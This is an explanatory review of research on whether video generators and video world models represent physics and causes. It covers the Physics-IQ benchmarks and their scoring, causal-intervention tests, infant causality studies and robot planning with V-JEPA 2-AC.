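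A signal that can be read from a network's internal states can also be useful even if the network doesn't use it. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) trained a checker on the internal states of generators and used it to drop unpromising videos partway through generation. With CogVideoX-2B, this matched using the same checker to pick the best of four finished videos, and took 37% less time. They tested the resulting videos on separate physics benchmarks, so the internal states help to predict how plausible a video will be. But the checker selects the videos, and without it the generator produces the bad ones as well.

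### Do physical facts drive the output?

These networks almost certainly encode position, speed and direction in simple scenes. There is good evidence that two generators encode gravity, but no evidence that any of the networks encode mass as distinct from visible size. Results on physical plausibility in general vary with the benchmark and the probe, and a good score may reflect visual regularities that have little to do with physical law.

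There is much less evidence that the network uses physical knowledge than that it contains it. The damage experiments show that some parts of a network affect motion in the video, but Li and colleagues' results show that motion can also be visible in a part that doesn't affect it. Direction is the only quantity here that researchers have changed inside a large video generator to produce the intended change in the video, and they succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts. A similar test for speed would raise the internal value by half and use a tracker to check whether the ball comes out from behind its screen in two-thirds of the original time.

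## Do generated videos follow physical laws?

In a surprise test, researchers supply the outcome, and the model only has to predict the possible version better than the impossible one. A video generator has to produce the outcome itself, so given a picture of a ball rolling towards a brick, it must show the collision and get the rebound right in every frame. Several diffusion models fail at this kind of task even though their internal states can be used to distinguish possible clips from impossible ones.

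A generated video can also obey every physical law and still show the wrong continuation of a scene. If a tennis ball rolls into a rubber duck, the duck may topple, slide or barely move, depending on the ball's speed and the duck's weight. A viewer who sees only the generated clip can judge whether its outcome is physically possible, but not whether it matches what the real ball and duck did.

### Filming the answer

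In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues built a benchmark called Physics-IQ from videos of real events. They staged 66 events, including collisions, spills, reflections and magnetism, and filmed each twice from three fixed angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

The model receives the first three seconds of a video, but not the true continuation, and must generate the next five. Many generators accept only a single image, so they get the last frame of those three seconds. In the domino events, the first domino has tipped in that frame but has not yet touched the second. Most models also get a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome. The researchers chose some unusual events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, so that a model could not succeed by reproducing common footage.

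A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, but a video clip does. Motamed and colleagues tested two generators with each as the starting point, and both did better with the clip. VideoPoet scored 29.5 out of 100 with the clip and 20.3 with the image, while Lumiere scored 23.0 and 19.0.

To score a video, the researchers mark every patch where the brightness changes between frames. Three measures compare the generated and real videos by overlap, which is the number of patches active in both divided by the number active in either. The first compares where anything moved at any time. The second compares the active patches frame by frame, so it also depends on timing. The third weights each patch by how often it was active, which separates a swinging pendulum from a ball that passes once. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two videos.

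Two real takes of the same event never match perfectly, because small differences in friction or release change the motion. The researchers therefore measure how closely the two takes match and use that as the standard for the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a ball crosses four patches of the picture, A to D. The table uses invented data to show which patch is active at each of four moments.

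| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First take | A | B | C | D |
| Second take | A | B | C | C |
| Generated video | A | A | B | C |

In the second take, the ball stops one patch short of where it stopped in the first. In the generated video, it starts slowly and stays one step behind the first take. The next table gives invented pixel errors for both videos, measured against the first take.

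| Measure | Second take | Generated video | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Where and when | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Where and how much | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Pixel error (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.25 |

The original score averages the first three ratios and subtracts the extra pixel error:

100 × [(1 + 0.33 + 1) / 3 − (0.008 − 0.002)] ≈ 77

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, revised the benchmark and its formula. Their score gives all four ratios equal weight:

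100 × (1 + 0.33 + 1 + 0.25) / 4 ≈ 65

In the original formula, the pixel error is so small that it barely affects the score. That formula also compares averages over the whole benchmark, whereas the revised formula scores each video separately and caps every ratio at 1.

The second take scores 100 by definition, but a third real take would average below 100. It would sometimes resemble the first take more closely than the second does and sometimes less, and because credit is capped at 1, the closer matches couldn't make up for the worse ones. Both versions also use one recording as the right answer, so a model can lose points for a different outcome that was just as possible.

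### The first scores

Motamed and colleagues tested eight model versions from 2023 and 2024. VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and Sora lowest, at 10.0. People also saw a large gap between generated and real videos. When they chose the more plausible video for each of 25 events, they picked any given model's video over the real one at most twice.

The paper is best known for concluding that visual realism doesn't imply physical understanding. The researchers measured realism by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro which of two videos was generated. Gemini picked out Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Sora was therefore the most realistic model by this measure, but it had the worst physics score.

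Sora is good evidence that realism doesn't guarantee correct physics, but these results don't establish that the two are unrelated. The correlation between them was −0.46, and with only eight models it would have to be stronger than about ±0.7 to be statistically significant. Without Sora, it changes to about +0.2. Sora also lost points for something other than physics, often cutting to a new shot when the prompt had asked for a fixed camera.

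### What the revision changed

Rädsch and colleagues found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59 of the recordings. For example, a mechanical grabber may keep moving after it releases a ball, and the original scoring counted that movement as part of the event. The team rewrote the prompts and froze the irrelevant parts of the recordings.

Some of the new prompts reveal more of the outcome. The original prompt for the tennis ball and the duck described the ball rolling towards the duck, and one generator made it stop on the way. The new prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck. This makes up for the missing information about speed, but the model no longer has to predict whether they will collide.

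The six generators in the study scored between 25.3 and 34.8 on the revised benchmark. Their ranking differed considerably from the one in the original evaluation (Kendall's τ = 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings).

A commercial video model's score is valid only for the date of the test, and part of it reflects how still the camera is. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 under the original rules and prompts. By April 2026, its score on the same test had fallen to 12.7. Better prompts raised that to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. A change in how OpenAI ran the service could explain the drop, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

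### The best scores of 2026

The table gives scores on the revised benchmark for models that start from a single image. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports the highest of 17 scores in a comparison from mid-September. Most of the other scores come from *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 27.7 |
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | 32.2 |
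| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 |
| FLUX 3 | 51.1 |
| FLUX 3, best of eight videos | 54.7 |
| K2V with the larger Wan2.2 | 55.0 |

Models improved quickly during the year, but differences of a few points between studies mean little. Cosmos3-Nano, for example, scored 29.1 in tests by Rädsch and colleagues and 37.3 in a comparison by O'Mahony and colleagues.

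K2V's score is better evidence about language models than about video generators. O'Mahony and colleagues left Wan2.2 unchanged and used a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to predict what would happen. The language model planned how the scene should look at several moments and directed an image editor to draw them, and Wan2.2 filled in the frames between. For a row of dominoes with a gap, the language model took more than five minutes to predict whether the chain would cross it. The score from the central camera fell from 56.0 to 40.2 when open-weight models did the planning and drawing.

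In another experiment, the researchers gave the smaller Wan2.2 six frames from the real video, and its score rose from 27.7 to 67.4. Wan2.2 is evidently much better at connecting known states than at predicting where things will end up. Even then it makes mistakes, such as letting a rolling ball curve between planned positions.

A physics module can help in a similar way. *MotionCore* (2026) reports that adding a learned simulator of rigid objects to a small version of Wan, without changing the generator, raised the model's score on part of the benchmark from 20.1 to 30.3.

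### Beyond the training range

Physics-IQ can't show how far an event is from a generator's training data, because companies rarely disclose that data. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training generators on videos of simulated objects that follow simple mechanics, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

The generators did well within the range of their training data and badly outside it, and making them larger did not fix this. Given an unfamiliar case, they tended to imitate the nearest training example. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), the generators prioritised matching colour, then size, then velocity and finally shape, so a model trained only on red balls and blue squares would be more likely to turn a blue ball into a square than to turn it red.

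A model that copies the speed of the fastest ball in its training data would also make a faster ball emerge late from behind a screen. If the fastest training ball moves at 40 centimetres a second, a ball travelling at 60 centimetres a second would emerge from behind a 60-centimetre screen after 1.5 seconds instead of one.

Motamed and colleagues cite the same study as a reason for optimism, because it suggests that models can learn physical laws from enough data. The two readings are compatible if "enough" means data that covers the cases the model will have to predict. But a model that needs such coverage has not learned the law in a general enough form to predict how a ball will move if it is faster than those in its training data.

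*PhysWeep* (2026) tests whether publicly available generators also fall back on familiar values when a prompt asks for something outside the usual range. In 110 attempts at a swinging pendulum with two out-of-range values, LTX-Video produced only one clip that passed the study's checks, too few to show whether the model copies the nearest familiar case or does something else.

Within a model family, larger models tend to score higher on Physics-IQ Verified. The two versions of Wan2.2 differ by 4.5 points, and the three sizes of Cosmos3 score 32.7, 37.3 and 42.7. But CogVideoX, with 5 billion parameters, scores about the same as the larger Wan2.2. These scores don't overturn Kang and colleagues' result, because a larger model trained on more footage may have a closer example to imitate. Testing this would require repeating the controlled experiment at today's scale, with known training data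 that leaves out a range of speeds.

### Can generators solve tasks nobody trained them for?

The best-known argument that general abilities are emerging comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), by Wiedemer and colleagues. They found that Google's Veo 3 could solve various visual tasks it hadn't been trained to do. Three of the researchers had also worked on Physics-IQ, so they knew well that a video can look realistic and still be physically wrong.

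If a generator solves a kind of problem it was never trained to solve, it probably isn't just copying a stored solution. But outsiders can't check what Veo 3's training footage contained, and success on selected tasks doesn't show how often the model would succeed on others.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, provide a more systematic test with 436 cases. The generator receives an image and an instruction, such as to show what happens when someone quickly pulls a tablecloth away. One language model then answers questions about the video, and another compares the answers with the expected ones. The main score is

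accuracy⁰·⁸ × dynamic accuracy⁰·²

where dynamic accuracy covers only questions about causes and the order of events. The second factor lowers the score of a video that looks right in still frames but gets there in the wrong way.

Seedance 2.0 scored highest of the 11 generators, with 39.8 out of 100. Veo 3.1-Fast scored 35.3 and Sora 2 scored 34.3, while the six open models scored between 14.4 and 17.9. The benchmark covers much more than physics, including what date a calendar will show tomorrow and how a home changes before Christmas, so a low overall score is weak evidence about how well a generator models mechanics. The low scores do show that the abilities Wiedemer and colleagues found are far from reliable across open-ended tasks.

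When Wu and colleagues described the expected change in the prompt, Sora 2's accuracy rose from 35% to 45%, and that of five open models rose by 10 to 15 points. *StrucPhysVideo* likewise found that captions focused on physics improved two generators' scores on Physics-IQ Verified. So some of the correct physics in generated video comes from the prompt, as Wang and colleagues suspected when they asked why a generated apple falls. *PhyWorldBench* tests the opposite case with "Anti-Physics" prompts, which ask for impossible events. If a generator shows the apple falling even when the prompt says it should rise, it is relying more on learned patterns than on the prompt.

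The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* reports that researchers still disagree about whether video generators count as world models. OpenAI has closed Sora as a commercial product but kept its team to work on world models.

### Who should judge a generated video?

Rankings of video generators often differ depending on whether they are based on human judgments, language models' judgments or measures of motion. In Motamed and colleagues' study, people compared four pairs of generators. In three pairs, they preferred the generator with the higher Physics-IQ score, by 22 votes to 3, 19 to 6 and 16 to 9. In the fourth pair, where the scores were close, they preferred the lower-scoring generator by 15 to 10.

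Human preference also depends on more than physics. Wu and colleagues' raters scored reasoning, consistency over time and beauty, and reasoning made up only 40% of the total. A public ranking based on which video people like better is even less of a physics test. In August 2026, MiniMax H3 was practically level with the leader, Seedance 2.0, on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, but it gets less than half of the possible points on Physics-IQ Verified.

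Language models are a cheap way to judge videos, but they can miss problems that people notice. In WorldReasonBench, people ranked Seedance 2.0 first and the two versions of Sora 2 fifth and sixth. A language model that compared videos in pairs ranked the two Sora versions first and second. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the fact that the model was given only eight frames of each video. In a 12-second clip, the frames are about a second and a half apart, so a ball could bounce or pass through a table between them. The model's choices matched people's on 89% of pairs with a large difference in quality, but only 47.5% of pairs with a small difference.

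The judge's overall ranking still correlates fairly well with the human ranking, at about 0.8, but almost all of that comes from the easy distinction between commercial and open models. Among the six commercial entries alone, the correlation is about −0.4. Wu and colleagues' question-based score has a correlation of about 0.8 within the same group.

Different language models also use the same scale differently. In *Phase-aware video generation for physics-grounded dynamics and interactions* (2026), four models rated one method's videos on three criteria. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 and DeepSeek-v4.1-flash's averaged 3.3. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared, and researchers who want to rank similar generators need human raters or a recording of the real event.

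### Picking the best of several videos

Many recent systems generate several videos and use a second model to choose one. This can help a lot when the generator is right only some of the time. If it gets an event right in 30% of attempts, at least one of eight independent attempts will be right about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). The system would succeed that often if the second model always chose a correct video when there was one.

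Real judges are much less effective. *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made three videos with MiniMax H3 for each event in Physics-IQ Verified. Choosing one at random gave an average score of 40.6. Choosing the one that V-JEPA 2 predicted best, a method called WMReward, gave 42.9. Choosing with GEOPHYS, which measures irregularity in the output of image encoders, gave 42.6.

V-JEPA 2's prediction error has a familiar weakness as a judge, because it also depends on how easy the content is to predict. In one case, it passed over a video in which a cup realistically gives way under a load. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure the error on clips that repeat single frames from the same video:

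reward = error on the frozen clips − error on the moving video

This cancels some of the effect of appearance. With further adjustments for where and when the errors occur, it raised the score to 44.5. Frozen clips are an imperfect baseline because, as Hristov and colleagues found, V-JEPA 2 often has higher errors on them than on real motion. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) instead prompts a language model to judge whether each video is physically plausible and chooses the one with the most confident yes.

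Rädsch and colleagues give the record on the original Physics-IQ as 62.6. The method that achieved it also uses V-JEPA 2 to improve a generator's output. That score isn't comparable with those on the revised benchmark, where using GEOPHYS to choose among several videos raised the generator MAGI-1's score from 30.2 to 33.7.

These gains show that a generator sometimes produces videos with better physics than its average. But the judge selects those videos, as with Tang and colleagues' checker, so FLUX 3's score of 51.1 for a single video is a better measure of the generator than its 54.7 for the best of eight.

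The judges in these studies aren't given the true continuation, so a robot or a film-maker could use the same method on a new scene. But a judge can pick a correct video only if the generator has made one. If a model always shows a fast ball emerging too late because it copies the fastest ball in its training data, the ball will be late in all eight attempts.

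## Do video models represent causes, or only what usually follows what?

Physics-IQ tests whether a video generator can predict what happened next in a recorded event, but not whether its prediction would change correctly if the experimenters had rolled a ball more gently or left out an object. A robot choosing between two pushes needs to predict how their results would differ, and a model that forecasts ordinary footage well may not be able to do that.

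### Three questions about a cup

Suppose a hand is about to push a cup across a table. We can ask three questions about it.

1. **Observation:** what will happen?
2. **Intervention:** what would happen if the hand pushed harder, or stopped?
3. **Counterfactual:** the hand has now pushed the cup, and the cup has slid 26 centimetres. How far would it have moved without the hand?

In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first answer is p(outcome | action) and the second is p(outcome | do(action)). The "do" means that someone sets the action, regardless of why people usually choose it. The third question is about one episode, so its answer also depends on whatever else affected the cup at the time.

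The first two answers can differ a lot. Suppose the cups in some footage are opaque and half of them are full. A full cup spills in 10% of gentle pushes and 60% of hard ones, and an empty cup never spills. People usually know what is in their own cup, so they push 90% of the full cups gently and 90% of the empty ones hard. We would expect these numbers in 200 clips.

| | Full cups | Empty cups | Spills | Share that spill |
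|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 90 | 10 | 9 | 9% |
| Hard push | 10 | 90 | 6 | 6% |

A model that learned this footage perfectly would predict fewer spills after hard pushes, and it would be right about any further footage of the same people. But a robot that can't tell which cups are full would do badly if it relied on these predictions. With c for the contents of the cup,

p(spill | hard) = Σ p(spill | hard, c) p(c | hard) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 6%

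p(spill | do(hard)) = Σ p(spill | hard, c) p(c) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 30%

If the robot pushed every cup hard, it would spill 30% of them, compared with 5% if it pushed them all gently. The cups' contents are a confounder, meaning they influence both how hard people push and whether the cup spills. More footage of the same kind would only make the 6% figure more precise. Footage of glass cups would help, because the contents would be visible, and so would footage of people who chose at random how hard to push.

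### Can a model learn about actions by watching?

Sometimes the footage doesn't show the action. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) gives the example of a television that keeps changing channel. From the video alone, nobody can tell whether the set is broken or someone off camera has the remote.

The usual reply is that video is full of people acting, often with their hands in view. Some models try to infer the missing actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* explains that these latent-action models learn an internal code for whatever change someone seems to have made between one moment and the next, and researchers can later relate these codes to a robot's real actions. The television paper also shows that variety among the people in the footage can help. If the channel changes differently depending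 on who is watching, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, the differences must come from the viewers' choices.

Aw and colleagues' model succeeded at predicting how objects respond to a hand, which gives this reply some support. However, they compared its predictions with real footage, so they tested it only on movements that a person had actually made.

Inferring actions can supply the missing labels, but the reasons for those actions remain hidden. In the cup example, the model is already given exactly how hard each person pushed, and it still arrives at 6%. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes a similar gap in recent theory, which shows that passive video can be enough to recover the state of a scene but does not establish that it reveals the effects of actions.

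This matters more in practice when people often act on something the camera can't see. A ball pushed off a table falls no matter why someone pushed it, so passive video may teach a good deal of everyday mechanics. It teaches less about weight, temperature and the contents of closed containers, because people adjust their movements to these.

### How psychologists test infants' sense of cause

In psychologist Albert Michotte's displays, one object moves up to another and stops, and the second object moves off. Adults see the first object launch the second. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) describes two controls that remove this impression. In one, the second object pauses before it moves, and in the other, the first object stops short of it.

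In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed such displays to six-month-olds. They habituated some infants to a film of one brick launching another and others to a version with a delay, then played the films backwards. Reversing either film changes the direction of movement, but reversing the launching film also swaps the roles, so that the brick that pushed becomes the one that is pushed. The infants' looking time recovered more when the launching film was reversed.

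*Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, Li and Carey, 2022) cites this experiment among the evidence that infants understand by six months that one object can set another moving by hitting it. Others doubt that the infants perceive causes. The infants may find an unbroken movement easier to remember as a single event, and so notice its reversal more easily. Infants' sense of cause also seems narrower than adults'. If the second object moves off too fast for a normal collision, adults still see the first as having set it moving, but infants of seven to eight months don't respond to the reversal.

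Psychologists also disagree about whether these impressions depend on experience. One theory is that adults match the display to collisions they remember, and a six-month-old has also had time to see many collisions. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that infants expect the second brick to stay still if the first one never arrives, which would be a belief about an intervention.

### Real videos played backwards

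Hu and colleagues played rendered clips backwards to V-JEPA to see whether it had learned about inertia. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the infant experiment in *YoCausal*, which tested 13 video diffusion models on 1,232 real clips of everyday events, physics experiments, people and animals. They measured how often a model had a higher denoising error for the reversed clip than for the original. They then used a language model to separate clips with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, from clips without one, such as a car driving along a road. The second group serves the same purpose as the delayed launch. The table shows how often people and three of the models identified the reversed clip.

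| | All clips | Causal clips | Other clips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| Wan 2.2, A14B | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| LTX-Video, 2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |

LTX-Video was the best at telling forwards from backwards, but it did no better on causal clips than on the others. The Wan models did somewhat better on causal clips. If the clips divide evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the largest difference for any of the 13 models is only about two standard errors above zero.

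The error also seems to depend on something unrelated to causes. HunyuanVideo had a higher error for the reversed clip than for the original in 86.5% of human-action clips but only 25.8% of general clips. A model that had learned nothing about the direction of time would score about 50%, so something must make the error lower for the reversed versions of the general clips, perhaps the way the model compresses video. Subtracting one group's score from the other's removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both groups.

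Xie and colleagues say they study visible cause and effect, not interventions. The real clips also differ in many ways besides causality. A closer copy of the infant test would use rendered launching films with and without a pause, which any simulator could produce.

### Answering questions about causes

Researchers can ask a language model directly what would have happened without a particular event. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), an early example, tested models on still images of the paths of two colliding balls. The models judged whether one ball would have gone through a gate without the collision.

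*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions about first-person recordings of activities such as cooking, climbing and basketball. Annotators wrote the questions, and the researchers removed about 39% of them because a language model could answer them without the video. Each remaining question has five possible answers and comes in two versions, with the wrong answers reworded and the order changed. A model has to get both right to get credit. The table compares people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models in the study.

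| Type of question | Question pairs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 288 | 76.0% | 90.6% |
| Planning | 141 | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| Hypothetical | 67 | 52.2% | 75.9% |
| Counterfactual | 89 | 49.5% | 76.6% |
| Anticipation | 208 | 45.2% | 83.5% |
| All | 793 | 61.7% | 84.8% |

The largest gap between Gemini and people is on anticipation, which is ordinary prediction of what comes next. The counterfactual questions are less causal than their name suggests. For example, the answer to whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away depends on spotting a ball on the floor. The clips averaged 25 seconds, but Gemini received only ten frames of each and had its reasoning mode switched off. The scores date from June 2025.

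*EgoSPARK* (2026), a newer benchmark of first-person video, found a different order of difficulty. Models did best on counterfactual questions (27.0% correct) and worst on hypothetical ones (11.6%). A category's difficulty seems to depend heavily on how people write the questions.

MVPBench tests physical understanding more broadly, with about 55,000 multiple-choice examples that include robot recordings and intuitive-physics videos. In *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) paired each video with a very similar one for which the same question has the opposite answer. A model must answer correctly for both videos to get credit, so always giving the same answer scores zero and guessing scores 25%. People scored 92.9% and the best open model 40.2%, which is what a model would score if it reliably answered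 about one pair in five and guessed the rest.

A model can answer wrongly even when its video network has the information it needs. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, attached a language model to a frozen V-JEPA encoder and asked it to compare speeds. A linear probe on the encoder got 86.7% of the items right, but the language model got 33.7%, about chance for three options. They then added training questions about clips they had reversed, mirrored or replayed at another speed, which changed the right answer but not the scene. The language model's accuracy rose to 92.8% with the encoder still frozen.

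Even correct answers to questions about a video can be misleading, because a language model may know them from text. Punzo and colleagues avoided this problem by turning MVPBench into a plausibility test that uses probes instead of a language model. Neither the answers nor the probe results show what a video model would predict after an intervention.

### Changing one thing in the scene

Researchers can test interventions directly by changing one detail of a scene and comparing the resulting videos. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave nine generators the same opening frame with two different prompts, for example with a car braking gently in one and hard in the other. The frames came from real driving and robot recordings, and none of the 319 prompt pairs revealed the outcome. A language model judged the videos and agreed with human labels 82% of the time, about as often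 as people agreed with each other.

Grok Imagine had the highest paired score, 51.7%. That score averages four checks, including one for matching backgrounds that a model would pass by producing the same video twice. The check on whether the outcomes differ in the right way is more informative. Grok Imagine passed it in 45.1% of pairs, Veo 3.1 in 44.8% and HunyuanVideo 1.5 in 10.7%.

On average, the models got the difference in outcome right in 40.4% of pairs that varied the force or extent of an action, but in only 14.2% of those that varied friction and 7.4% of those that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond better to changes with obvious visual effects. A heavy cup and a light one can look identical in the opening frame, in which case the prompt is the only evidence of the difference.

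They also emphasise that two videos can each look plausible and still fail to differ as they should. This happened less often than the headline scores suggest: the outcome check failed in only 8.3% of the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check. Most failures therefore involved at least one video that was already faulty, for example because the car didn't brake as prompted.

*Physion++* (2023) has nine scenarios in which the outcome depends on a hidden property: mass, friction, elasticity or deformability. The viewer isn't told the property in words and has to infer it from how the objects move earlier in the video. This would be a good way to test whether a model can tell a steel ball from a painted wooden one by what happens when each hits something.

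A model should also ignore changes that don't affect the physics. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) uses rendered scenes of falls, collisions and objects passing behind others, and varies the camera position, the setting, the object or its colour. Moving the camera doesn't change the physics, but it considerably changed the quality of every model's videos. Changing the colour had the least effect.

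The best model, MiniMax H3, succeeded on 36% of videos. Success also required a stable background and objects that kept their appearance, so the score doesn't measure physics alone. Begiristain and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency measure compares the quality of the videos, not their content, so a model that was equally bad in every version would count as consistent.

CausalCascade tests whether generated videos show the changes that should follow from altering an object, and no others. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated scenes with chains of collisions. They then deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and reran the simulation. If removing a ball in the simulation stops one row of blocks from falling but doesn't affect a second row, the generated videos should show the same result.

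The nine open generators responded only weakly to such changes, but they also struggled with the original scenes. The overlap between the movement in their videos and the simulated movement averaged 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.043 when the timing also had to match. A model that can't produce the original chain of collisions can hardly show how removing a ball would change it, so the test can't yet isolate a failure to understand causes. Tests of action-conditioned models, such as the reversed-action test by Hristov and colleagues, partly avoid this problem because the action is a separate input.

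### What would have happened without the hand?

Even a model that predicts every intervention correctly may be unable to answer the third question. Suppose it predicts that the hand's push moves a cup 20 centimetres, but the cup slides 26. Someone may have bumped the table, adding 6 centimetres, or the table may have been wet, so that any push moved the cup 1.3 times as far. Without the hand, the cup would have moved 6 centimetres in the first case and stayed still in the second.

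To choose between these answers, a model must first infer the hidden circumstances from what actually happened, a step called abduction. It then changes the action and predicts again under the same circumstances. Without abduction, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that current driving models can show what might happen if a car took a different path, but not what would have happened if it had taken that path on a particular recorded drive. This is because the models receive the new path and the footage up to the moment of decision, but not the footage of what followed.

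*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that models trained on ordinary recorded transitions cannot answer such questions on their own, however much data they have. It also offers a correction that needs no retraining:

estimate = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

For the cup without the hand, this gives 26 + 0 − 20 = 6 centimetres. The estimate is right if someone bumped the table, since a bump acts as a separate force and the proof covers such disturbances. It is wrong if the table was wet, because water changes how far the same action moves the cup, and the paper lists disturbances that scale an action's effect among the cases where the method fails.

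On four simulators, the correction raised R² for counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96% with the same models. It works best over short intervals, because the bound on its error grows with the square of the time step. It can fail where a small difference in movement has a sudden effect, as when the cup reaches the edge of the table.

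## Can a robot plan with what a video model has learned?

A robot with a model that predicts the results of its actions can use it to plan, in a loop:

1. Propose many sequences of actions.
2. Predict where each sequence would lead.
3. Score each prediction by its distance from the goal.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence.
5. Look at the scene again and start over.

Suppose a robot has to move a cup 12 centimetres to the right in two pushes. The robot's model predicts that the cup moves 80% as far as the robot pushes.

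| First push | Second push | Predicted position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5 cm | 8 cm | 4 cm |
| 10 cm | 5 cm | 12 cm | 0 cm |
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm | 4 cm |

The robot picks the second plan and makes its first push. But the table is sticky, so the cup moves 6 centimetres instead of 8, only 60% as far as the push. If the robot now made the 5-centimetre push it had planned, the cup would stop 3 centimetres short. Instead, the robot looks again, sees that 6 centimetres remain and chooses a push of 7.5. The cup moves 4.5 centimetres and stops 1.5 short, so looking again has halved the error even though the model is as wrong as before.

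Real robots have too many possible actions to list. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method, which samples actions at random, keeps the ones with the best predicted results, samples new actions near those, and repeats. The goal is usually a photograph, so the planner compares representations instead of positions. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the score that the planner tries to minimise is

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

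where z is the representation of the current image, s the position of the arm, a₁ to a_T the proposed actions and z_g the representation of the goal image. P applies the predictor once for each action.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings from Droid, a collection of recordings of people operating a Franka arm (a common research robot) by remote control. The recordings include failed attempts, and Assran and colleagues used no labels for which task was attempted or whether it succeeded. They then tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with a single camera and no further training.

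The planner sampled 800 actions in each of ten rounds and looked only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied the long-range part of the plan by giving the planner three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place.

One comparison system was Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which learns to imitate recorded robot actions. The other was NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator, which the researchers had trained further on Droid to predict the results of actions. They tested Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

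| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | – |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% | 70% | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

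Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, so a score of 65% across both laboratories' 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 points. V-JEPA 2-AC's lead with the cup is too large to be luck, but it and Octo scored similarly when the arm already held the box. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking and placing the box than at just grasping it. Since a robot has to grasp a box before it can place it, the two sets of trials probably differed in difficulty.

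V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos took four minutes on the same graphics card, even though Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidate actions. A pick-and-place attempt takes up to 18 actions, so planning takes up to about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Predicting representations, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, was therefore far more practical for planning, but the comparison doesn't show which model would choose better actions if both evaluated the same number of candidates.

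It's also unclear how much V-JEPA 2's pretraining on a million hours of internet video helps V-JEPA 2-AC plan. V-JEPA 2-AC keeps the encoder from that training but not the predictor, and it encodes each frame separately, as a still image. Its new predictor must have learned the effects of actions largely from the robot recordings. (Xie and Alanwar's finding that V-JEPA 2's predictor loses track of hidden balls may not apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, since the predictor was replaced.) DINO-WM, which plans in simulated tasks, uses an encoder trained only on still images, so some planning is possible without pretraining on video.

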